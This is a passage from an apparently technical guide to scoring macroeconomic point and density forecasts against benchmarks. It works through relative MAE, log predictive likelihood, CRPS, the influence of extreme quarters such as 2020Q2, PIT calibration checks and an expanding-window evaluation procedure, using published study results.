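The two comparisons in this row agree. For a normal density with the right centre and spread, the MAE is proportional to the standard deviation $\sigma$, and the expected LPL is a constant minus $\ln\sigma$. Two such models with a relative MAE of 0.95 should therefore have an ALPL difference of about −ln 0.95, or 0.051. If a table showed a relative MAE of 0.95 next to an ALPL difference of 0.30, better point forecasts could explain only a small part of the density gain.

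*Time-varying Factor Augmented Vector Autoregression with Grouped Sparse Autoencoder* (Luo, Paige and Griffin, 2025) follows the same convention for US quarterly data, reporting MAE as a ratio to the benchmark and ALPL as a difference from it. It also reports the benchmark's actual scores, so readers can recover any model's MAE by multiplying and its ALPL by adding, and can see whether a 5 percent reduction in MAE is a tenth of a point or a hundredth.

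### Why a ratio of log scores is meaningless

An MAE of zero means perfect forecasts in any units, and changing the units multiplies every MAE by the same number. If an economist writes 2 percent growth as 0.02 instead of 2, MAEs of 1.52 and 1.60 become 0.0152 and 0.0160. Their ratio is still 0.95, but the gap between them shrinks from 0.08 to 0.0008.

A log score of zero has no such meaning. It only says that the density at the outcomes was typically one per unit, which depends on what the unit is. As shown earlier, recording growth as a fraction instead of in percentage points adds 4.61 to every log score, and a ratio doesn't survive such a shift:

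| How the series records 2 percent growth | Benchmark ALPL | Model ALPL | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (percentage points) | −2.10 | −2.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 (a fraction) | 2.51 | 2.56 | 1.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 (units of eight points) | −0.02 | 0.03 | −1.4 | 0.05 |

The forecasts are the same in every row, and the difference in ALPL between the two models is always 0.05. But a reader who treats ratios below one as good would prefer the new model in the first row and the benchmark in the second. With a slightly different unit, the benchmark's ALPL would be exactly zero and the ratio would be undefined.

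In *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) describe software that compares models through ratios of their average scores, and warn that all the scores must have the same sign. That condition is necessary but not sufficient for log scores, since the first two rows of the table both satisfy it and still point in opposite directions.

### Log score gains as improvements in probability

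Sums of log scores over long samples are hard to interpret, but exponentiating the average score makes them easier to understand. *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models* (Amisano and Geweke, 2012) does this for three models of the US economy: a dynamic factor model, a DSGE model and a VAR. Each model forecast seven series jointly, one quarter ahead, in each of the 184 quarters from 1966 to 2011, using an expanding window that starts in 1951.

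Each model has two predictive densities. The plug-in density uses the single most probable set of parameters, while the full Bayesian density averages over the posterior. The log scores, summed over 184 quarters and averaged over the three models, were −1176.26 for the plug-in densities and −1101.11 for the full Bayesian ones. The gap of 75.15 log points is 75.15 / 184 = 0.408 per quarter, and $e^{0.408} = 1.504$. Averaging over the posterior therefore raised the predictive density at the observed outcomes by 50.4 percent, as a geometric mean over quarters and models.

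That joint density covers seven series, so a 50 percent gain in it amounts to about 6 percent per series if spread evenly (1.06 to the seventh power is roughly 1.50). The joint gain is therefore less impressive than a 50 percent gain for GDP growth alone would be.

In the same study, the full Bayesian factor model beat the full Bayesian DSGE model by 13.17 log points. This is a Bayes factor of 524,000 to 1, but only 7 percent more density per quarter. The per-quarter figure is more useful for judging how much the forecasts improved. The odds assume that one of the two models is true, an assumption Amisano and Geweke reject for their own models, whose probabilities failed calibration tests.

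### How a stronger benchmark shrinks the gain

Amisano and Geweke's best forecast was an equally weighted pool, the simple average of the three full Bayesian densities. Its log score was −1036.72. How large its gain looks depends on the comparison:

| Benchmark | Benchmark's log score | Pool's gain, log points | Extra density per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three plug-in models | −1176.26 | 139.54 | 113.5% |
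| Average of the three full Bayesian models | −1101.11 | 64.39 | 41.9% |
| Best single model (the factor model) | −1083.86 | 47.14 | 29% |
| Pool with weights re-optimized every quarter | −1043.41 | 6.69 | 4% |

The pool's forecasts are the same in every row, but the density they assign to the outcomes is more than double that of the plug-in models and only 4 percent higher than that of a serious competing pool. The study reports the 113.5 and 41.9 percent figures, and the other two follow from its log scores.

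Percentage gains multiply. Moving from plug-in to full Bayesian densities gains 50.4 percent and pooling gains another 41.9 percent, for a combined factor of 1.504 × 1.419 = 2.135. In log points, the two gains are 75.15 and 64.39, which add to 139.54.

The 41.9 percent figure is also measured against the average log score of the pool's members, and a pool can't score below that benchmark. The log of an average is never below the average of the logs, so this holds in every quarter, even if the models are poor. The best single model is a more demanding benchmark, though an economist would have known only in hindsight which model that was.

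### Four common benchmarks

**A random walk.** The no-change forecast is easy to compute, and for some series it is very hard to beat. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that it is the best possible forecast if the series really is a random walk, so any gain over it in that case is luck. Exchange rates are the famous example. Meese and Rogoff argued in 1983 that no economic model could systematically beat the random walk, and a 2013 review by Rossi confirmed it. In *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle*, Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song (2025) report better predictive distributions from economic models whose coefficients can change over time or switch off, even when they allow for stochastic volatility. Allowing for it matters particularly for ALPL, because a changing variance improves a random walk's densities without changing its point forecasts.

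For GDP growth the random walk is a weak benchmark, because growth has little memory. In the earlier autoregression, where the coefficient on last quarter's growth is 0.3, the correlation between growth in one quarter and growth $h$ quarters later is $0.3^h$. If growth has variance $s^2$, the random walk's error has variance $2s^2(1 - 0.3^h)$. A forecaster who always predicts the historical average has an error variance of just $s^2$. The relative RMSE of this very lazy forecast is therefore

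$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(1 - 0.3^h)}}$$

or 0.85 one quarter ahead, 0.74 two quarters ahead and 0.71 four quarters ahead. With normal errors the relative MAE is the same.

*Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026) tests text-based predictors against a random walk benchmark. For GDP growth, every model beat the random walk at every horizon, with a relative RMSE between 0.64 and 0.77. If that growth series has as little memory as the example, the historical average alone would also score in this range from two quarters ahead. The inflation results are more mixed, with ratios of around 0.6 to 0.7 at two and six quarters but 0.96 to 1.06 at four quarters, where no gain was statistically significant.

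**An autoregression** is usually a fairer benchmark for growth than a random walk. In the example above, the historical average has a relative RMSE of 0.74 against the random walk two quarters ahead, and 1.00 against the autoregression. Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri use an autoregression with two lags and a flat prior because it is explicit, stable in small samples and common in the inflation literature. It also has an exact formula for its one-step predictive density, so its one-step LPL contains no simulation error.

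A multivariate benchmark can show whether a new feature improves a model's forecasts only if the two models differ in that feature alone. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* compares a BVAR with time-varying parameters and stochastic volatility to a BVAR with constant parameters and constant volatility. The skill score measures the combined effect of both changes, so it can't show which one helped.

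Economists have used stochastic volatility for decades, and a new model that includes it often beats a constant-volatility benchmark for that reason alone. In the comparison of lag lengths in *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models*, described earlier, every version with changing volatility looks like a success against the constant-volatility VAR, but not against the other versions. Even the lead of 2.17 log points, spread over 255 months, amounts on average to less than 1 percent more predictive density per month.

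Panelists in a survey of professional forecasters have information that a quarterly model doesn't use, such as monthly data releases and policy announcements. Becker and colleagues cite US evidence that this judgment helps most at short horizons, where surveys are hard to beat. A model that beats an autoregression by 5 percent may still do worse than the survey.

Readers can often change the benchmark of a published table by dividing one relative MAE by another or subtracting one ALPL difference from another, since both operations cancel the original benchmark. *LGB+* (2026), which tests machine-learning methods on macroeconomic data, includes the Survey of Professional Forecasters as a competitor. For GDP two quarters ahead, the survey's relative MAE for 2007Q2 to 2019Q4 is 0.93, and that of the best of nine models is 0.88. The best model's MAE relative to the survey is therefore 0.95, and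 only two of the nine models beat the survey. For 2022Q1 to 2025Q1, the survey's relative MAE is 1.34 and the same model's is 1.10, a ratio of 0.82, and seven of the nine models beat the survey. The later period has only 13 quarters, so it provides little evidence on whether surveys have become easier to beat.

Results against a survey can also depend on a few quarters. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) adjusts the average survey forecast for its past errors. For unemployment, one version of the adjustment has a relative RMSE of 1.09 over 2000Q1 to 2025Q2, but 0.95 when 2020 to 2022 are excluded.

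### A published table, cell by cell

*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) combines the one-year-ahead inflation densities that forecasters submit to the European Central Bank's survey. Its benchmark gives every forecaster the same weight. The table below reproduces eight of the paper's 16 columns as rows and adds a relative RMSE computed from the RMSEs. LPDR is the log predictive density ratio, and positive values favour the alternative over equal weights.

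| Combination | RMSE | Relative RMSE | LPDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (EW) | 2.0777 | 1 | – |
| EW LOCF | 2.1410 | 1.030 | −8.44 |
| EW ASMI | 2.1672 | 1.043 | 2.18 |
| Inverse-MSE weights | 2.0676 | 0.995 | −0.85 |
| Synthesis, ρ = 0 | 2.2566 | 1.086 | 27.17 |
| Synthesis, ρ = 0.5 | 1.9976 | 0.961 | 31.19 |
| Synthesis, ρ = 0.9 | 1.9171 | 0.923 | 31.14 |
| Synthesis, ρ = 0.99 | 1.9988 | 0.962 | 31.10 |

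The first row is the benchmark. Its RMSE of 2.08 percentage points is large for inflation, and a 1 percent improvement would lower it by about 0.02 points. The LPDR cell in that row has a dash because the difference between the benchmark and itself is zero.

EW LOCF and EW ASMI are variants of equal weighting. EW LOCF is worse than plain equal weights on both the point and density scores. EW ASMI's point forecasts are 4.3 percent worse than those of plain equal weights, but its density forecasts are slightly better. Inverse-MSE weights, which favour forecasters with smaller past errors, improve the RMSE by half a percent and lower the density score. Both of these changes are so small that inverse-MSE weights can fairly be read as no different from equal weights.

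The last four rows show the study's own method, with the tuning parameter θ* set to zero and another, ρ, taking four values. With ρ = 0.9, the RMSE is 7.7 percent below the benchmark's. That is the best of the 12 settings in the full table, but a forecaster couldn't have known that in advance. The settings on either side lower the RMSE by about 4 percent, which is a safer estimate of the method's gain.

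The LPDR of 31.14 must be a sum over the evaluation period, because an average that large would mean that the method put about 30 trillion times as much density as the benchmark on a typical outcome. Dividing it by the number of outcomes makes it comparable with an ALPL difference. With 80 outcomes, for example, it would be 0.39 per forecast, or 48 percent more density. These forecasts look a year ahead, so exponentiating the sum doesn't give odds.

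With ρ = 0, the point forecasts are 8.6 percent worse than the benchmark's by RMSE, but the densities are far better by LPDR. The same is true for the other two values of θ*. Using only one of these measures would therefore lead to opposite decisions about whether to adopt the method, depending on which was chosen.

### Averaging over variables and horizons

A study with 20 series and four horizons has 80 relative MAEs, and readers want fewer numbers. The way an economist averages them can change which model wins. Take two invented series, where the interest rate is in percentage points:

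| Series | Benchmark MAE | Model MAE | Relative MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.00 | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| Interest rate | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Averaging the MAEs first gives 1.13 for the model and 1.10 for the benchmark, so the ratio of averages is 1.03 and the model looks less accurate. Averaging the two ratios instead gives 0.925, which favors the model. The ratio of averages is a weighted average of the two ratios, with weights proportional to the benchmark's MAEs. GDP growth gets 91 percent of the weight here because its errors are larger numbers. Recording the interest rate in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) would lower the ratio of averages to 0.82.

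Bosse and colleagues describe the same effect in epidemic forecasts, where the targets with the highest counts dominate average scores. *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* combines RMSEs across variables by averaging their squares and taking the root, which gives variables with large errors even more weight. If the numbers above were RMSEs, the combined ratio would be 1.05, the same as for GDP growth alone, and the interest rate would have almost no influence. This formula makes sense only when the variables have similar scales, for instance after dividing each series by its standard deviation.

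Averaging relative MAEs across series avoids the problem of units, but the arithmetic mean can make each of two models seem worse than the other. Suppose a model has a relative MAE of 0.5 on one series and 2.0 on another. The arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the model seems 25 percent worse than the benchmark. If the two models swap roles, the ratios become 2.0 and 0.5, and the mean is again 1.25, so the original benchmark now seems 25 percent worse. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because it is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 2.0} = 1$ in both cases.

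The geometric mean is therefore the better default for relative MAEs. It averages their logs, so a halving and a doubling cancel out. The choice hardly matters for ratios close to one. For example, 0.90 and 1.05 average to 0.975 arithmetically and 0.972 geometrically. However, one very good series can outweigh many slightly bad ones in a geometric mean. With nine series at 1.05 and one at 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.975, even though the model lost on nine of the ten. Reporting the number of wins next to the average would reveal this.

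ALPL differences are easier to combine across series because the units cancel within each one, so a plain average is enough. The exponential of that average is the geometric mean of the density ratios over all series and quarters. This mean is not the gain in the joint density, which also depends on how the series move together.

Averages over horizons can hide the most useful result, such as a change in which method forecasts best. Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri found that factor models forecast Thai inflation best at short horizons and that regressions with strong shrinkage did best at longer ones. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026) reports monthly results relative to an autoregression with one lag. In 2020 and 2021, its method generally trailed its rivals but ranked first at the twelve-month horizon.

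Scores relative to a benchmark also depend on the choice of series. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* forecasts 20 series against a demanding benchmark, a large VAR with stochastic volatility. Its main text focuses on eight of them, which don't include GDP growth, and reports notable gains over the benchmark for three of the eight. The results for the other series are in a supplement. An average over the eight would be weak evidence of how the model does on the full panel.

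Missing forecasts also make scores hard to compare, especially in surveys, whose members come and go. A forecaster who skipped 2020 would have a lower MAE than an equally good one who answered every quarter. Bosse and colleagues handle this with a tournament in which the software computes, for each pair of models, the ratio of their average scores on the forecasts both made. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios, which the software can divide by the baseline model's relative skill. Bosse and colleagues advise leaving out forecasters who made fewer than half of the forecasts, since some pairs would otherwise have no quarters in common.

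## Why the two scores can disagree, and how single quarters sway them

A model can beat the benchmark on MAE and lose to it on ALPL, or the reverse. Sometimes the model improves the spread of its densities but not their centre, which raises the ALPL and leaves the MAE unchanged. In other cases, a few extreme quarters determine the comparison on one score but barely affect it on the other.

### Better spread, same centre

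Stochastic volatility is the usual example, as in the earlier illustration with calm and turbulent quarters. In real models it also moves the point forecasts a little, because estimation gives less weight to turbulent quarters. According to Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025), in *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, Todd Clark showed in 2011 that stochastic volatility is crucial for BVARs meant for density forecasting, and many later studies have confirmed it.

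In one study, the point and density scores sometimes disagree. Its model lets the volatility and skewness of shocks change over time and affect the levels of output growth, inflation and a corporate bond spread. The US data start in 1875, the first estimation sample ends in 1974Q4, and the forecasts reach eight quarters ahead. A competing model has the same kind of shocks, but their volatility and skewness don't affect the levels of the series. For inflation, the full model's RMSE was 3.3 to 7.5 percent higher than the competing model's, while its tail-weighted CRPS was 3.4 to 13.5 percent lower. Letting volatility and skewness affect the levels therefore made the central forecasts of inflation worse and the tail forecasts better, though the CRPS gains were statistically significant only at the three longest horizons.

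Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, built examples where the cause of the disagreement is known. In one, they generated 100,000 observations where $y$ equals $x$ plus a fat-tailed Laplace shock. One model had the right line but assumed normal shocks. The other assumed Laplace shocks but forced the line to cross the vertical axis at 0.45 instead of zero. On 395,000 new observations, the model with the wrong line had the higher average log likelihood (−1.389 against −1.420) but also the larger RMSE (1.025 against 1.000). Its MAE must have been about 4 percent larger too, at 0.738 against 0.707, because the average log likelihood of a fitted Laplace model is −1 − ln(2 × MAE).

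In another of their examples, the true curve is a sine wave plus noise with a variance of 0.1. One model fit the wave and had an RMSE of 0.355, but Deshpande and colleagues had fixed its noise variance at 1.6, which made its forecast band four times too wide. The other model missed the wave and had an RMSE of 0.737, but it estimated its noise variance and had the higher log likelihood. Under the normal formula, an RMSE of 0.355 with a variance of 1.6 gives an average LPL of about −1.19, while an RMSE of 0.737 with a matching variance gives about −1.11.

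The test samples in both examples were so large that chance can't explain the result. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that researchers should state their goal before choosing a score that fits it. If a central bank publishes only a central projection, a model like the one that recovered the sine wave is the better choice. If it publishes a fan chart, it would first need to correct that model's bands.

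### One quarter in eighty

Suppose two models both missed GDP growth in 2020Q2 by 30 points, one with a normal density whose standard deviation was 3 and the other with a standard deviation of 10. By the normal formula given earlier, their LPLs are

$$-0.92 - \ln 3 - \frac{30^2}{2 \times 3^2} = -52.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -0.92 - \ln 10 - \frac{30^2}{2 \times 10^2} = -7.7$$

The gap is 44.3 log points. Over 80 quarters, this one quarter moves the ALPL difference by 44.3 / 80 = 0.55, eleven times the 0.05 difference in the earlier results table. It adds 30 / 80 = 0.375 to both MAEs, which leaves the difference between them unchanged but moves the relative MAE slightly toward one. For example, MAEs of 1.52 and 1.60 would become 1.895 and 1.975, and their ratio would rise from 0.95 to 0.96.

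The wider model deserves this credit if it widened its density because volatility had started to rise, but not if its density is just as wide in every quarter. If its standard deviation is always 10, while growth in ordinary quarters has a true standard deviation of 2.7, it loses about 0.84 log points to the narrower model in each ordinary quarter. It would take 53 such quarters to offset the gain from 2020Q2. The wider model would therefore win on ALPL in an evaluation sample of 40 quarters that included the pandemic, even though its density is too wide to be useful in ordinary quarters.

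Gaps in published results can be far larger. Ferreira and colleagues also compared their model with one that has stochastic volatility but no skewness, using a tail-weighted log score averaged over the eight horizons and summed from 1975Q2 to 2023Q1. For output growth, their model scored 4,577 points lower, and 4,530 of those points came from the pandemic quarters, 2020Q1 to 2021Q2. Its tail-weighted CRPS for the full sample was only 5 percent worse. Their model scored 1,085 points higher than the competitor without the link to the level of the series, but it gained 1,108 points in the pandemic quarters and was 23 points behind over all the others.

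The reported gap to the volatility-only model during the pandemic is 906 points per quarter. A normal density loses that much only when the outcome is about 43 standard deviations from its centre. A gap this large means that a density was practically zero where the outcome fell, and we can learn almost nothing from it about how the model forecasts in other quarters.

### Cumulative score charts

A chart of running totals makes such quarters visible. For models A and B, the economist plots

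$$C_T = \sum_{t \le T} \left(\text{LPL}^{A}_t - \text{LPL}^{B}_t\right)$$

against time. The line rises while A is doing better, falls while B is, and jumps when a single quarter matters a lot. Its final height divided by the number of quarters is the ALPL difference.

Let A be the narrow model from the 2020Q2 example and B the wide one. Suppose B is wide only in that quarter, and A scores 0.05 better in each of the other 79 quarters of the evaluation sample, which runs from 2005Q1 to 2024Q4.

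| Last quarter included | Cumulative LPL difference (A minus B) |
|---|---|
| 2020Q1 | 3.05 |
| 2020Q2 | −41.25 |
| 2024Q4 | −40.35 |

A results table would show only an ALPL difference of −0.50, even though A was better in 79 of 80 quarters. A chart of the cumulative difference would rise slowly for fifteen years, drop sharply in one quarter and then start to rise again. The same chart for absolute errors would have no such drop, because both models missed by 30 points in that quarter.

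*Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* includes both kinds of chart for 2008–09 and 2020–21, with cumulative squared errors for the point forecasts and its large VAR benchmark as the zero line. In one-quarter-ahead forecasts, most of the new factor models fell behind the benchmark on both measures at the start of 2008. For most of the eight series shown, they overtook it within a few quarters, and the recoveries were clearest for interest rates and spreads. For hourly earnings, the models with static factors lost ground again toward the end of the crisis, while the main dynamic versions, whose factors follow their own autoregressions, did not.

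The pandemic charts start similarly, with a small loss in most series and then a large gain. Static factors did better for prices at first, but dynamic factors did better as inflation persisted into 2021. An average over the two years would hide this change. In the four-quarter-ahead charts, the main movements for interest rates and consumer prices came three quarters later than in the one-quarter charts, because a forecast made just after a shock is scored three quarters later.

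The study also splits the gains by period. The figures below are percentage reductions in the sum of squared errors relative to the benchmark, for one-quarter-ahead forecasts from the versions without the volatility-in-mean effect. "Normal" covers all quarters since 2000 outside the two crises.

| Series | Factors | Normal | 2008–09 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Dynamic | 6.6 | −15.6 | −11.6 |
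| GDP growth | Static | −7.5 | −122.2 | 5.8 |
| PCE inflation | Dynamic | −7.1 | 6.4 | 30.9 |
| PCE inflation | Static | 6.6 | 6.3 | 15.7 |
| Federal funds rate | Dynamic | −31.6 | 56.8 | 46.0 |
| Federal funds rate | Static | −47.8 | 48.8 | 58.2 |

For the federal funds rate, the factor models were much worse than the benchmark in normal quarters and much better in both crises. The study emphasizes these crisis gains, which hold for interest rates and spreads. For GDP growth, however, the dynamic version did worse than the benchmark in both crises, and the static version's squared errors in 2008–09 were more than double the benchmark's. The choice of model therefore depends on whether one is forecasting GDP or interest rates.

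### The continuous ranked probability score

Many economists deal with extreme quarters by changing the density score. The CRPS compares the forecast's cumulative distribution $F$ with a step that jumps from zero to one at the outcome $y$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{z \ge y\}\right)^2 dz = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2} E|X - X'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, and lower scores are better. The first expectation is the average distance between a draw and the outcome, and the second lowers the score of a more spread-out forecast. Without the second term, a forecaster would do best to put all the probability on the median.

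For a point forecast $x$, the CRPS is the absolute error. The forecast's cumulative distribution is a step, $F(z) = \mathbb{1}\{z \ge x\}$. It differs by one from the outcome's step, $\mathbb{1}\{z \ge y\}$, for $z$ between $x$ and $y$ and equals it everywhere else, so the squared difference integrates to $|x - y|$. The second formula gives the same answer, since every draw equals $x$ and the spread term is zero.

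The CRPS therefore has the same units as the variable and can be compared with an MAE, so a survey that publishes only point forecasts can be compared with a model that publishes densities.

For a normal density with standardized error $z = (y - \mu)/\sigma$, the formula is

$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z) - 1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right]$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density. In the 2020Q2 example, it gives 28.3 for the model with a standard deviation of 3 and 24.4 for the one with 10. The wider density is still better, but the gap of 3.9 points moves an 80-quarter average by only 0.05. If the wide model has a standard deviation of 10 all the time, it loses about 1.1 points of CRPS in each ordinary quarter, and four ordinary quarters are enough to cancel its pandemic gain. Under the log score it took 53.

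*Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* gives the two reasons that macroeconomists most often cite for preferring the CRPS, which are that it gives credit for probability close to the outcome and that it is less sensitive to outliers. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) illustrate the first in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* by comparing two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and forecast G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. F has the better log score, −9.37 against −9.69, because its wider density is slightly higher at 190. G has the better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9. This score approximates the CRPS using a median and a set of intervals. If the count were hospital beds and planners prepared for the 95th percentile, they would have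 had 128 beds under G and 118 under F. Both are far too few, but G would have been more useful.

### In defence of the log score

Bracher and colleagues cite Winkler's view that local scores, such as the log score, suit inference about which model the data support, while scores sensitive to distance, such as the CRPS, suit many decisions. They add that if a single misguided forecast could do great harm, the CRPS may look lenient and the harsher log score may be the right choice. This might apply to a central bank whose model gave a deep recession almost no probability. One-quarter-ahead log scores can also be converted into odds between models, but the CRPS can't.

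Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, study how scores behave when some outcomes are harder to predict than others. They call a score locally scale invariant if a small error in the forecast's centre or spread, proportional to the true standard deviation $\sigma$, receives the same penalty whatever $\sigma$ is. The log score has this property. For the CRPS and absolute error the penalty grows in proportion to $\sigma$, and for squared error in proportion to $\sigma^2$.

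If a model's predictive standard deviation is twice the true one, its expected LPL falls by 0.32 both in a calm quarter, with a true standard deviation of 1, and in a turbulent quarter, with a true standard deviation of 5. Its expected CRPS, however, rises by 0.09 in the calm quarter and by 0.46 in the turbulent one. Average CRPS therefore mostly reflects performance in turbulent quarters, even if no outcome is an outlier.

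Bolin and Wallin tested whether this matters for choosing models. They simulated 500 series of 600 observations each from a stochastic volatility model, assuming for simplicity that the forecaster could observe the volatility. They compared the true model with versions whose overall scale was too large or too small. The true model ranked first considerably more often under the log score than under the CRPS. Macroeconomic samples are much shorter than 600 quarters, so a score that uses the data less efficiently is at a disadvantage.

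The CRPS isn't fully protected against outliers either. Bolin and Wallin call a score robust only if it stays bounded as the outcome moves away from the forecast. Under a normal density, the log score worsens with the square of the distance and the CRPS worsens in proportion to the distance, so neither is robust. Under a Laplace density, both worsen in proportion to the distance. The log score's extreme reaction to 2020Q2 is therefore partly due to the normal density, and would be weaker under a model with fatter tails.

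They also give an example with two outcomes where both the log score and the CRPS pick the wrong model. Both models centre their forecasts exactly on the first outcome, but model 1 has a standard deviation of 0.01 and model 2 has 0.1. Both miss the second outcome by more than four points, with standard deviations of 0.80 for model 1 and 0.85 for model 2. Model 1 was far better on the first outcome and about equally bad on the second, yet model 2 has the better average log score (−6.38 against −6.42) and the better average CRPS (1.97 against 2.02).

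Their alternative is the scaled CRPS, which divides the average distance from the outcome by the forecast's own spread:

$$\text{SCRPS}(F, y) = \frac{E|X - y|}{E|X - X'|} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln E|X - X'|$$

With this sign, lower is better. The scaled CRPS is proper and locally scale invariant, and it can be computed from draws alone. Model 1 has the better score in the example. The scaled CRPS did about as well as the log score in the volatility simulation. However, it can't score a point forecast, because the spread in the denominator is zero, and it is no more robust than the CRPS.

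On balance, the log score is the better default for comparing macroeconomic models with changing volatility, provided the study shows how much single quarters contribute. The CRPS is a useful second score, particularly for forecasts that users will act on. Ferreira and colleagues report both, following a 2015 study of volatility models by Clark and Ravazzolo. Their results for the bond spread show why both are needed. Over the full sample, their model's tail-weighted CRPS was 9 percent better than that of the model with only stochastic volatility, but its tail-weighted log score was 3,237 points worse.

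### What to do about extreme quarters

**Dropping the extreme quarters** is the simplest remedy. It removes the 0.55 from the ALPL difference in the example, but also the quarter in which density forecasts mattered most. If forecasters know that an economist will leave slumps out of the evaluation, they have no reason to put any probability on them. Results without 2020 and 2021 usefully supplement the full-sample results, as long as the same quarters are excluded for every model.

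**Reporting subsamples** keeps all the evidence, though a subsample of eight quarters is weak evidence. The choice of periods can also hide large gains or losses. Ferreira and colleagues split their US results into the Great Inflation, the Great Moderation, the financial crisis, the pandemic and the quarters since. For the bond spread, their model gains a total of about 340 log score points on the volatility-only model across these periods, but loses 3,237 over the full sample. None of the periods covers 2015 to 2019, so the missing loss of almost 3,600 points must come mainly from those years, and a cumulative chart would have shown it.

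**Modelling the outliers** addresses the cause of these extreme scores. Suppose the narrow model in the 2020Q2 example replaced its normal density with a Student *t* with 5 degrees of freedom and the same scale of 3. Its LPL for that quarter would be −11.2 instead of −52.0. If shocks in the other quarters were normal, the fatter tails would lower its average LPL in those quarters by only about 0.03. Over 80 quarters, the model would gain about 41 points in 2020Q2 and lose less than 3 in the rest. A forecaster in 2019 would have had to choose the fat tails without knowing about the pandemic, so a model that adds them afterwards has an unfair advantage on 2020 data.

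**Trimming the scores** means replacing any LPL below a floor with the floor. With a floor of −10, the narrow model's −52.0 becomes −10 and the gap shrinks from 44.3 to 2.3. The FluSight Challenge, a US influenza forecasting competition, used this floor. Bracher and colleagues point out that the trimmed score is no longer proper.

Suppose a forecaster believes a recession has a probability of 1 percent, and log scores are floored at −5. Reporting 1 percent gives an expected score of 0.01 × ln 0.01 + 0.99 × ln 0.99 = −0.056. Reporting zero gives 0.01 × (−5) + 0.99 × 0 = −0.050, which is better. The floor therefore gives forecasters an incentive to report zero for small risks. A floor of −10 limits this incentive to much rarer events, but those are the events that made the economist want a floor.

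Bolin and Wallin's robust CRPS avoids this problem by capping both $|X - y|$ and $|X - X'|$ at a constant $c$ inside the expectations. The score is still proper, but the evaluator has to choose $c$, and a fixed cap gives less weight to quarters in which the true uncertainty is large.

### Checking calibration

MAE, ALPL and CRPS only rank models. The winner may still give probabilities that nobody should rely on. Economists check this with the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability a forecast gave to values at or below the outcome:

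$$z_{t+h} = \int_{-\infty}^{y_{t+h}} p(u \mid y_{1:t})\, du$$

If the densities are right, the PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and, one quarter ahead, independent over time. At horizon $h$, the forecast periods overlap, so PITs up to $h - 1$ quarters apart are correlated even for a perfect model.

Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, sort the probability integral transforms (PITs) into five equal bins, each of which should hold 20 percent. With 80 independent forecasts, the usual 95 percent band for a bin's share runs from about 11 to 29 percent. Too many PITs in the outer bins mean the densities are too narrow, too many in the middle mean they are too wide, and a sloping histogram means the centre is off.

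Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and two models forecast normal densities with the right centre but standard deviations of 2 and 3. The model with 2 scores better on both ALPL and CRPS, but about 5, 26, 39, 26 and 5 percent of its PITs would fall into the five bins, so the histogram would show that its density is much too wide. If the standard deviation were only 20 percent too large, the middle bin would hold 24 percent and each outer bin 16 percent. A sample of 80 forecasts is too small to reliably distinguish these shares from the 20 percent per bin expected of a correct density.

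Rossi and Sekhposyan applied several such tests to models of US output growth and inflation that use many predictors and assume normal densities. They tested whether the PITs were uniform, uncorrelated and stable over time, and chose not to rank the models. Most models failed at least one test. A simple average of the models' densities did much better for output growth, and an average weighted by the models' posterior probabilities did much better for inflation. The tests do not account for uncertainty in the estimated parameters.

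A forecast with a better score often still has calibration problems. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* forecasts four US series from 1980Q1 to 2013Q2 using a VAR in which a few common factors drive all the changes in the coefficients. This generally improved the CRPS for output growth over a standard VAR with time-varying coefficients. But the 68 percent intervals for output growth rarely passed the tests for both correct coverage and independent misses, and the failures were worse eight quarters ahead.

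A forecast can be well calibrated without being informative. A forecaster who issues the historical distribution of growth every quarter will produce roughly uniform PITs if the future resembles the past, without reacting to the news. The PITs will be correlated over time if growth is, and the forecaster's ALPL will be lower than that of a calibrated model that uses recent data.

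## Running an expanding-window evaluation step by step

Each of the scores so far is computed from a list of forecasts that the economist could have made in the past. A loop over forecast origins produces that list, and small choices inside the loop can change which model scores best.

### The procedure

1. Choose the variables to forecast, the transformation of each series, the horizons, the models, the benchmark and the first origin. Write these choices down before looking at any scores.
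2. Assemble the data a forecaster would have had at the current origin, and do all scaling with those data alone.
3. Estimate every model on those data, including any choice of lag length or prior.
4. Simulate each model forward to the longest horizon. For each variable and horizon, store the median of the draws and the mean and variance that each parameter draw implies.
5. Compute the absolute error of each median and the LPL of each density at the outcome.
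6. Add the next quarter to the estimation sample and return to step 2, until no outcomes remain.
7. For each variable and horizon, average the scores over the quarters that all models share. Then compute the relative MAE and the ALPL difference.

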